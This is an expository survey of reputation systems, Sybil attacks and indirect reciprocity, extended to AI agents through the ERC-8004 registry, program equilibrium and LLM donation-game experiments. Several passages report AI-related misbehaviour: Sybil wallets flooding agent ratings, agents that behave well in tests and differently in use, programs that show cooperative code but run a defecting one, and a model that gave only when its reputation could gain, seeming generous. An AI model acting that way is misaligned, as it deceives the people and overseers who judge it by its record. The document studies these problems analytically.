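People can be limited to one name each without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick explain how with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A woman writes her new name on a letter, seals it inside and signs the envelope. An intermediary checks her signature, confirms that she hasn't had a name before, and signs the outside without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. She can then take out the letter and use it to prove that her new name is valid, though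 the intermediary hasn't seen the name. She should wait a while before using it, because the intermediary could otherwise guess that the newest name belongs to the last person who asked for one. Encryption can do the same thing with computer files.

The intermediary still needs a reliable way to tell people apart. Because people get a separate name for each setting, a cheat who is thrown out of one setting can start over in another.

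### What an established name is worth

If buyers follow this logic, they should pay less to a seller with a new name, even an honest one. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested this in *The value of reputation on eBay* with co-author John Swanson, a postcard dealer. Buyers on eBay could rate a seller after each sale, and Swanson's account had a net score of more than 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one.

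The researchers analysed 198 of the pairs. Lots sold 63% of the time under the established name and 56% under the new ones. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%.

Swanson packed and shipped the cards with the same care under every name, so an honest seller earned less on the new accounts because buyers allowed for the risk that he might cheat. On a typical $15 lot, the difference is about $1.20. A seller who kept a buyer's $15, sent nothing and opened a new account would lose that gain after about 13 sales at the lower price. The discount lasted at least that long, since some of the new accounts collected a dozen or more positive ratings during the experiment and buyers still did not pay them measurably more.

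Part of the 8.1% may not have come from the public score. People who had already bought from Swanson and rated him accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots under his established name, but only 11% under the new names. Some of them may have bid more because they knew him.

Bad ratings had less effect than the theory requires. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each, then compared them with new accounts that had only praise. The accounts with complaints sold 14 of 35 lots, and the others sold 16. Buyers' willingness to pay did not differ measurably either. The sample was small, and the complaints came from accounts with no record. But the researchers think most buyers looked at the net score next to the seller's name and never clicked through to the complaints. If so, a new seller could have cheated one or two buyers without needing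 to change his name.

### One party with many names

A cheat can also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The phone seller's rival might open twenty accounts as imaginary customers and praise himself from each. This has the same effect as buying fake reviews, but he doesn't have to find anyone willing to write them.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric formula for reputation scores can protect a site against fake identities, except useless ones such as a formula that gives everyone the same score. A formula is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who holds which place in it. The proof rules out even symmetric formulas that give more weight to praise from well-regarded people.

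Suppose the rival creates a false identity for every member of the site, including himself, and has them rate one another exactly as the real members do. He then controls a replica of the whole network, which contains a copy of the most trusted trader. A symmetric formula has to give that copy the same score as the original.

To tell the two apart, a formula needs a starting point that a cheat can't replicate. One option is for each member to start with the people who have actually helped her. Suppose Nora belongs to a network whose members do jobs for each other, and Otto has worked 10 hours for her. Under a maximum-flow rule, she credits strangers through chains of past work, and no chain can carry more credit than the fewest hours in any of its links. If Otto invents three members and reports that each worked 10 hours for him, Nora will credit each of them with 10 hours. None of them can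 outrank Otto, because their credit reaches her only through him.

Yet Otto still profits if Nora treats the three as separate people, because they can claim 30 hours of help between them. Thirty such members could claim 300. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, proved that this problem affects every system in which one trusted member can secure help for any number of strangers. They also designed a system that prevents these unlimited gains by passing on trust in a weaker form, but under their assumptions, any system that passes on trust at all remains open to smaller attacks.

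In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) set out requirements that put a fixed limit on how much help an attacker can get for each hour of real work he does, however many identities he creates. He has to keep working to keep taking, so he can't drain the network. But if the limit is three hours, for example, he can still get 30 hours of help for 10 hours of work, while an honest member gets 10. The requirements therefore protect the network better than they protect honest members from being outcompeted.

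### A public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a set of rules for recording the identities and ratings of AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks and pay each other without a person approving every step. It launched in January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Within days it was also running on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone with a digital wallet can rate it. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet and rate them from there.

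In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find coordinated reviewers, they traced where each reviewer's wallet first received money and flagged wallets that shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
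| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical fee for submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Shared funding is a sign of coordination but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people can get their first coins from the same place. The reviewers' behaviour adds to the suspicion. The largest groups worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels. Almost none of the ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that x402, a payment system for AI agents, relies on there.

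Among agents that also had ratings from reviewers who weren't flagged, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of the flagged activity looks like automated filler rather than a campaign for or against anyone in particular.

Deliberate attacks would be easy, though. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. On Base, such an attack would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent with traceable income had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times as much. An honest agent's good record there is therefore worth little, because a rival can buy an equally good one or ruin hers for almost nothing.

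It isn't clear whether anyone has lost money this way. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents offered a service, depending on the blockchain, and Xiong and colleagues did not study the effects on customers. The designers of ERC-8004 meant people to rely on ratings filtered by outside services, not on the raw average, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system the designers had in mind for judging reviewers did not exist yet. The study recommends using medians, requiring proof of a real transaction and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. It also suggests limiting the influence of each person or firm instead of each wallet, which again requires some way to tell which wallets share an owner.

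### Whether an AI agent has a name to lose

Better registries may not be enough to make reputation work. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation can't govern agents built on language models. Such an agent consists of a model, written instructions, tools and stored memories, and its owner can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. They compare this to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states. They list eight conditions for reputation to work and argue that these agents undermine all of them.

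| Condition | What it requires | The problem with language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings are about the party one deals with now | Owners can swap the parts under the same name |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | New instructions, or just a long conversation, can change how an agent acts |
| Iteration | The same parties meet repeatedly | The next meeting may be with a different combination of parts |
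| Memory | The party and the community both remember | Owners can erase an agent's memories, and attackers can plant false ones |
| Observability | Others see or hear about conduct | An agent can behave well in tests and differently in use |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad name hurts its owner | The model itself doesn't change during use, so punishment leaves no lasting mark |
| Costly identity | New names are expensive | Copies are almost free |
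| Social learning | Others learn from a cheat's punishment | Each agent works in isolation and doesn't see what happened to the others |

Hu and colleagues argue that people meet these conditions more or less automatically because each of us has one body that lasts, suffers and can't be copied.

An agent's record is less reliable when its identity is easy to change, discard or copy. Suppose a travel-booking agent has 5,000 satisfied customers. Its owner could switch it to a cheaper, less careful model overnight and keep the ratings. If the ratings turned bad, the owner could delete the agent and start an identical one under a new name. Someone else could copy the agent, alter it and attract customers because it seems so much like the original. An agent could also build up a long record of tiny, honest deals within hours, then cheat on a large one. Making newcomers wait or complete a set number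 of deals before they are trusted would hardly slow such an agent down, so newcomers would have to give up something of real value.

The first of these problems is serious, because customers can learn little about the new travel agent from ratings of the old one. But contrary to the argument, reputation can reduce cheating even if agents don't mind a bad rating. The players in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations learned nothing and felt nothing when others refused to help them, yet defectors still died out in many runs because they earned less. Likewise, an AI agent's bad rating can lead customers to stop hiring it and its owner to replace it with a more honest one.

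Friedman and Resnick found that a good deal of cooperation survives with free pseudonyms if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players at first. Hu and colleagues therefore also overstate the effect when they write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when pseudonyms are free.

As an alternative to reputation, Hu and colleagues want to restrict and monitor agents while they work. One of their proposals would tie an agent's name to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, and reset its reputation whenever any of these changed. That would make records meaningful again, at least between changes. But every reset would turn the agent into a newcomer, so an honest owner who improved his agent once a month would have to rebuild its reputation each time.

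### Records for owners, developers and models

If an agent can shed its record, customers could instead keep a record on someone who can't, such as its owner. Hu and colleagues accept that this works today for services with an identifiable operator. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for decisions they didn't understand or control. Some agents may also end up with no owner, for example if they earn enough to pay for their own computing.

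Hu and colleagues discuss a legal remedy proposed by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib: companies that AI systems run and humans own. Such a company could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name, so both it and its owners would have something to lose. Hu and colleagues welcome the idea but point out that it makes the owner accountable, not the agent. That may be enough for a customer who wants honest service, as long as the owner can't cheaply replace the company with a new one.

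A reputation record could also attach to the model an agent runs on. Hu and colleagues cite an index of AI agents in which most products rely on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. When one copy of a model cheats, customers may reasonably suspect the other copies.

A reputation shared by all copies of a model could deter even cheating that is very unlikely to be discovered. Suppose 10,000 copies sell phones for different owners. Each can gain 200 euros from a fraud that has one chance in a thousand of being discovered, and each has a reputation worth 1,500 euros. A single independent seller would profit from the fraud, because its expected loss is only 1.50 euros. But copies of the same model are likely to act alike in the same situation. If they all commit the fraud, about ten cases will be discovered, and the chance that none is discovered is less than one in 20,000.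 If customers then lose half their trust in every copy, each copy loses 750 euros, far more than it gained.

The risk of being caught grows with the number of copies only if each fraud has some chance of discovery, so cheating in 10,000 copies is no riskier than cheating in one if nobody could ever trace the fault.

The deterrent also depends on who decides whether to cheat. A copy that chooses independently and counts only its own earnings has little reason not to cheat, since most of the damage falls on the other 9,999 copies. The developer earns money from all the copies, so it loses from every customer who leaves, and it can train the model not to cheat. This loss is large only if customers know which model they are dealing with and can switch to another. With three main model families, they may have few alternatives.

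Customers also have to judge whether to blame the model or its owner. The same model can be honest under one owner's instructions and dishonest under another's, so a scandal may reveal more about the owner than about the model. If customers blame the model anyway, an agent that refuses to cheat loses business because other copies cheated. Its own good conduct does little to repair the shared record, because it is only one of 10,000 sellers contributing to it.

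## Agents that meet only once

A cheat who keeps using the same name can still escape retaliation if he never sees his victim again. How safe he is depends on who hears about the cheating and how many other people he deals with.

A tourist who buys a fake antique abroad won't return to the shop, but her review can put off the next customer. Reputation works in such cases because Nowak's condition, q > c/b, doesn't require any two people to meet twice. At a weekly market where thirty masked farmers trade sealed sacks, nobody can identify a cheat to anyone else, but he keeps dealing with the same people, so the harm he does may come back to him through them. Cheating has no later effect on the cheat only when the two parties have neither a record nor a community in common, as when two strangers swap currency on a night train.

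### Cheating that spreads

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Kandori proved that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience. Each member cooperates until someone cheats him, then cheats everyone he meets. Economists call this contagion, because each victim passes the cheating on.

Suppose Hugo, Mia, Paul and Rosa are masked traders who pair off at random every day. Each pair plays the donation game in both directions with b = 3 and c = 1, so two honest traders earn 2 each. On Monday Hugo cheats Mia and earns 3. On Tuesday Hugo cheats again, and so does Mia, because she was cheated. With probability 1/3 they meet each other and earn nothing, while Paul and Rosa trade honestly. Otherwise Hugo and Mia cheat one each of Paul and Rosa, and from then on all four cheat and nobody earns anything. Whenever trade collapses, Hugo has exploited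 exactly two people.

If traders value the next day at β times the present one, Hugo does better to stay honest when

**2/(1 − β) > 3 + 6β/(3 − β)**

At β = 0.9, honesty is worth 20 and cheating about 5.6; the two are equal when β is about 0.54. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, give a general method for such calculations and find that agents in larger populations must be more patient for honesty to last.

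| Number of traders | β must exceed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 2, always the same pair | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |

The requirement grows slowly because the number of cheats roughly doubles each day at first. Even a group of 1,000 traders would stop cooperating within about two weeks.

The harder problem is getting Mia to do her part. Cheating on Tuesday earns her 1 more than honesty, whoever she meets, but it brings the collapse closer. With four traders, the extra 1 is worth more to her than delaying the collapse, but with 1,000 traders and a β above about 0.97, the delay is worth more, so she would rather stay honest. If victims stay honest, the threat of collapse doesn't deter Hugo from cheating. Kandori avoids this in his proof by assuming that cooperating with a cheat is so harmful that victims don't risk it again. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that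 this harm has to become implausibly large as the population grows.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round everyone sees the same random number, such as a lottery result, and if it is high enough they all go back to cooperating. Victims then gain less by not retaliating, because an amnesty may soon end the cheating anyway. The possibility of an amnesty affects incentives in the same way as less patience. If β is 0.99 and there is a 5% chance of an amnesty each day, the traders act as if β were 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. That is high enough to deter Hugo and low enough for Mia to retaliate.

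Ellison also found a way to do without the lottery. If the market opens five days a week, traders can treat each weekday as a separate game, so that someone who is cheated on a Monday cheats only on Mondays. The next Monday is five market days away, and 0.99⁵ is about 0.95, which is again in the right range.

Under Kandori's strategy, a single slip eventually ends cooperation for everyone. Ellison's amnesties keep cooperation nearly efficient if slips are rare enough, which in a large population means very rare. If each of 1,000 traders slips once in 10,000 days, somebody slips about every ten days, while a 5% daily chance of an amnesty produces one only every twenty days on average. Cheating would then be widespread roughly two days in five, even if everyone otherwise kept to the strategy.

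An amnesty also does nothing about people who always cheat. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show that a small fraction of agents with fixed habits is enough to break contagion. They add that people in experiments don't behave as contagion predicts.

Shops pose a further difficulty because only the seller can cheat. A customer who gets a bad phone from one seller still expects the next to be honest, so has no reason to stop buying. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a scheme that works in large, patient communities, but it is complicated. As Pei describes it, victims keep buying until a later period when every seller is supposed to deliver poor goods.

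A scrupulous agent can't take part in contagion, since it requires victims to cheat people who have done nothing wrong. If Mia, Paul and Rosa all refuse to cheat and keep trading, Hugo earns 3 every day and the other three average less than 2.

### Warnings from trader to trader

Honest traders could instead refuse to deal. Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, gives players this option to test a claim by the philosophers Thomas Hobbes and David Hume that breaking promises is irrational because nobody trusts a known promise-breaker again. Two traders who keep an agreement earn 1 each. A cheat earns 2 from an honest partner, who loses 2. Two cheats lose 1 each. If either trader refuses to deal, both get 0.

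Hobbes and Hume are right if some institution announces who has cheated. If traders find a partner every round and every offence becomes public, they do better by being honest as long as they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. If only a quarter of offences become public, they must value the next round at least 80% as much.

Vanderschraaf then removed the announcements and simulated 1,750 agents who wandered over a grid and dealt with those they met. Honest agents kept blacklists, refused to deal with anyone on them and exchanged lists with each partner. This strategy worked well against agents who always cheated but shared truthful lists, when half the population was honest. Vanderschraaf next let the cheats behave honestly two thirds of the time and put their own victims on their blacklists. These cheats earned more than honest agents throughout when the population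 was equally divided.

| Share of cheats | How often they cheat | Lie about victims? | Who earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always | No | Honest agents |
| 95% | Always | No | Cheats |
| 25% | 1/3 of the time | Yes | Cheats at first, then honest agents |
| 50% | 1/3 of the time | Yes | Cheats |
| 75% | 1/3 of the time | Yes | Cheats, while honest agents made a loss |
| 50% | 3/4 of the time | Yes | Cheats until about round 600, then honest agents by a little |

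The lie works because an honest agent who believes it refuses to deal with the victim, and so never sees the cheat's name on her list. Cheating only occasionally also helps the cheat, because most of his partners have no complaint against him.

The honest agents in these simulations believed every list, whereas the students in Samu and Takács's experiment gave little weight to a smear from someone with a bad reputation. Judging sources better would catch only some of the liars, because a cheat who treats most partners well has a good reputation with them. The number of honest agents also mattered a great deal, and when they made up three quarters of the population, even lying cheats eventually fell behind.

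### What a short record can support

People often know a few of a stranger's past acts but not why he did them, which is more than rumour but less than a full history. Whether this is enough to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c), which is 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1.

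In Heller and Mohlin's model, players see a random sample of a stranger's past acts, and a few agents follow fixed habits whatever the payoffs. If defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector (g > l), universal defection is the only stable outcome, however many acts players see. If it gains more against a defector (l > g), cooperation can survive even when players see only two acts. Players then cooperate with a stranger who defected in neither, defect against one who defected in both, and sometimes defect against one who defected once.

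The reason is a more general form of Leimar and Hammerstein's objection to image scoring. Defecting damages a player's record equally whoever the partner is. Players will therefore treat honest strangers and cheats differently only if defecting gains them more against a cheat (l) than against an honest partner (g). Animals that mob a predator meet this condition, because attacking is much more dangerous when the partner hangs back. In the donation game the two gains are equal, so a player has no self-interested reason to treat cheats and honest partners differently.

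Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, obtain a stricter condition for records that count how often a player has defected. Players cooperate with anyone whose count is below a limit K and defect against everybody else. K can't be too low, because honest players sometimes get a black mark by mistake and would run out of chances. If it is too high, players with clean records can cheat several times for free. A suitable K exists only if

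**g < l/(1 + l)**

When g is 0.5, l must therefore be above 1. At l = 2.5, at most about 71% of players can be cooperators when lives are long and mistakes are rare. The donation game always fails the test because its g equals l, and l/(1 + l) is smaller than l.

Heller and Mohlin found that cooperation can be stable in every prisoner's dilemma if observers see only how a player treated partners who cooperated. A website could do this by publishing complaints only from customers who had kept their side of the bargain. An honest trader could then turn away cheats without harming her record. Clark and colleagues likewise found, in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), that records support more cooperation when they can reflect what both parties did.

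Many real records show that a deal went wrong but not whose fault it was. Each act of cheating then marks both the cheat's record and the victim's. If strangers shun a trader with a marked record more than half the time, each conflict leads to more than one new conflict, and trust breaks down. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation with such records requires g < (l + 1)/2, which in the donation game means that b must be more than twice c. The jump start described earlier easily meets this condition, but the tow does not.

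Honest deals also go wrong by accident. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, calculate the resulting loss when everyone can see a stranger's past successes and failures, but not who caused the failures. They consider only arrangements in which two partners never defect on each other when both would gain by cooperating. If 10% of honest deals fail, a large community can achieve at most 97% of the full value of cooperation for favours like the jump start, and at most 69% when b = 3 and c = 1. If 12% fail, the second figure drops to zero. Fixed pairs lose less from accidents, because in a community the punishment spreads to innocent people. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that large communities are best at supporting dealings with small stakes.

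### Why people are generous to strangers

People often help strangers even when reputation, partner choice and indirect reciprocity don't seem to apply. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a foreign town she doesn't plan to revisit.

In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues attribute generosity in single meetings to uncertainty about whether the partners will meet again. In their simulations, some agents always defected and others played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Selection favoured cooperation among these uncertain agents even when the signs pointed to a single meeting.

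Refusing a stranger by mistake can lose an agent much more than giving by mistake. Suppose half of all strangers play tit-for-tat, and a relationship that continues lasts ten more rounds. With b = 3 and c = 1, giving to a stranger reduces an agent's payoff by 1. Refusing a tit-for-tat player whom she meets again forfeits ten rounds of cooperation worth 2 each, or 20 in total. If w is the chance of meeting again, giving is better when w × 0.5 × 20 > 1, or when w is above 10%. An agent who is 85% sure she will never see a stranger again should therefore still give.

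McNally and Tanner objected that the simulation left out second chances, and Zefferman then tested the objection with strategies that could repent or forgive (Raihani and Bshary, 2015, *Why humans might help strangers*). The advantage of cooperating in apparent one-shot meetings shrank greatly, and in some cases selection favored defecting. In the example above, suppose an agent who refused at first can make amends by cooperating in the second round while her partner retaliates, after which both cooperate. Her mistake then loses her 3 instead of 20, and giving to strangers is worthwhile only if w is above two thirds. When Raihani and Bshary wrote, it was still an open question whether people forgive a bad start.

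Uncertainty about witnesses could have a similar effect, since a person who wrongly thinks she is alone may lose her reputation. Another explanation is that groups whose members helped one another outcompeted other groups. Raihani and Bshary doubt that this accounts for the laboratory results, because participants have no particular reason to assume an anonymous partner belongs to their group. A talk abstract, *Super-additive cooperation*, reports that neither repeated meetings nor group competition reliably supports cooperation by itself when people can choose how much to give.

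### When both sides know it is the last meeting

All the explanations based on mistakes assume an agent that can't tell a single meeting from the start of a relationship. A computer program that its owner creates for one purchase and deletes afterwards may be able to tell. If w is zero, an agent that gives to a stranger loses 1. Better prediction also reduces generosity when the agent is still uncertain. In the tit-for-tat example, an agent that can pick out the meetings where w is only 5% will refuse to give in all of them.

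A scrupulous agent behaves the same whatever the probability w of meeting its partner again. It therefore falls further behind its rivals as they get better at recognising last meetings, unless something within the meeting rewards it.

One remedy is to divide the exchange into steps. The two strangers on the night train can swap their money five euros at a time, so whoever stops early gains five euros at most. Raihani and Bshary cite models in which such repeated decisions sustain cooperation within a single meeting. But if both traders know which step is the last, a selfish trader has no reason to complete it. His partner can foresee this and stop one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each step before that, back to the first.

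### Reading the other agent's program

Agents that have never met and will not meet again may still be able to inspect each other. Gauthier's translucent people can judge one another's dispositions only imperfectly, but a computer program can show its entire text.

*Program equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) studies one-shot games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players have no records and will never meet again.

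Inspection can also reveal a willingness to cheat that an agent's record doesn't show. If the phone seller's rival were a program, a buyer could find the line of code that makes it cheat when the fault is untraceable. Buyers could therefore reward agents for refusing to cheat even when nobody would otherwise have seen the refusal.

Tennenholtz's program is too strict for practical use, because two honest programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proposed a more tolerant one in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because there is no valid proof that such a program cooperates.

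Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each waits for a proof about the other and it seems that both searches could fail. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose a proof of P exists.
2. Each FairBot will find it, and so will have a proof that the other cooperates.
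3. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, which makes P true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem relies on a sentence S that states "if S is provable, then P". Logicians can construct such sentences in any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, and the two together give a proof of P. We already know that if P is provable, P is true, so P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is what S states. So S is provable, and P follows.

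FairBot as described can search for a proof forever. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that limit the length of the proofs they consider, and showed that these programs can also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) replaces proofs with simulation. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two copies of this program always stop and cooperate, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates unconditionally. A player who instead submits a program that always defects saves c but loses b with probability 1 − ε. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the player saves 1 but loses 2.85 on average.

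Inspection doesn't protect an agent that helps everyone. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but exploits an unconditional cooperator. A scrupulous agent is safe from PrudentBot only if her rules let her withhold cooperation from those who would cheat her.

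All of this assumes that each agent runs the code it shows. A cheat can show FairBot's code but run a program that defects, and he then earns 3 where an honest player earns 2. Each side therefore has to verify the other's program and everything that can influence it, including later instructions from its owner. A third party could run both programs on a computer that neither player controls, but the players would still need to know that the third party was honest. If they trusted it that much, it could also hold the goods until both had delivered.

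Agents that run on language models are harder to inspect, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. But a model can write a short program to act on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where language models submitted programs that could read one another. The study examined how well models could predict what a program would do, and what kinds of programs they wrote over repeated games. Some programs were cooperative and others deceptive, so an agent that reads its partner's program also needs to be able to detect deception in it.

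## Reputation experiments with AI agents

Language models can also play the donation game. Researchers describe the rules in a prompt, show the model its partner's record and ask it to choose an action.

In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024) gave 12 large language model (LLM) agents 10 units each. A donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient got twice that amount. The donor saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on up to three steps back. No two agents met twice in a game. After 12 rounds, the richest six survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations.

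Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, those running on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. The Claude agents failed to become more cooperative in two of their five runs. First-generation donors in those two runs gave an average of 44% and 47% of their units, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Cooperation may grow only if the first generation is generous enough, just as discriminators can spread only once they are fairly common, but five runs are too few to establish this.

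It is also unclear how much of the trend came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The way each model rewrites strategies could produce such trends even if survival were random.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents choose their partners. They ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini and told some to care about the common good and others about themselves. After meeting a partner, an agent could write down an opinion of it, gossip about it, and keep or drop it as a contact. The table shows how often agents cooperated near the end of three games, the second of which was a voluntary energy-saving programme much like the one in California.

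| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Opinions only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents recorded opinions of those they had met. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of gossip was positive, so it gave few warnings. The same agents could meet again, so direct reciprocity may explain much of the cooperation. Some agents also had instructions to be helpful from the start.

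### Selfish agents that gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed both of these advantages. Their prompts told each of the nine agents to maximise its own payoff, and each of the 36 possible pairs met only once. The agents played the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and each was a donor four times and a recipient four times. Only the recipient saw what the donor did. It then posted a public message, which later donors could read, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

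Zhu and colleagues first worked out what perfectly selfish players would do. They looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player could gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game.

1. If the players know which round is the last, the only equilibrium is that nobody ever gives.
2. The same is true of an endless game in which only the donor and recipient know what happened.
3. If everyone sees every act in an endless game, cooperation can be an equilibrium when γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the weight that players give to a payoff one round away.
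4. If everyone sees only the recipients' messages, the condition is the same.

The threshold comes from a player who alternates between the two roles. If it gives now and others keep cooperating, its payoffs are −c, then b, then −c again, which add up to

**−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)**

An agent that refuses saves c but never receives help again, so its total is 0. Giving is therefore better when γ is above c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. But nobody giving is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium agents will reach.

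In the proof of the fourth result, donors help anyone who hasn't been reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal. This is image scoring, so it faces Leimar and Hammerstein's objection that a donor with a clean record does better to help a known cheat than to refuse and be reported. The proof has a gap because it doesn't check this case. Agents that write in ordinary language could avoid the problem by explaining why a refusal was justified. The recipients' honesty is also fragile, because their messages never affect their own payoffs in the proof, which gives them no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

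The experiments tested eight models. Each game had nine agents, all running on the same model. The table shows how often donors gave. The last four models are the ones the study classes as reasoning models.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, last round known | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
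| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |

The game always stopped after 36 meetings, but the prompts told agents that it would continue indefinitely, except in the third column of figures. γ was 0.99 in the first two columns.

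In theory, selfish agents can sustain cooperation only in the second column. DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved exactly as this predicts, always giving when its reputation could benefit it and never giving otherwise. Like the selective cheat, it would have seemed unconditionally generous to anyone who judged it by its record in the gossip games. GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, gave almost every time there was gossip, even when giving could not benefit it.

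### Changing what agents can say

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0. In one version, the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In the other, agents had to work out the meaning themselves. A third experiment kept the written messages but let donors report on their own behaviour, truthfully or not.

| Model | Written gossip | 1 or 0, meaning explained | 1 or 0, meaning not explained | Donors also report on themselves |
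|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |

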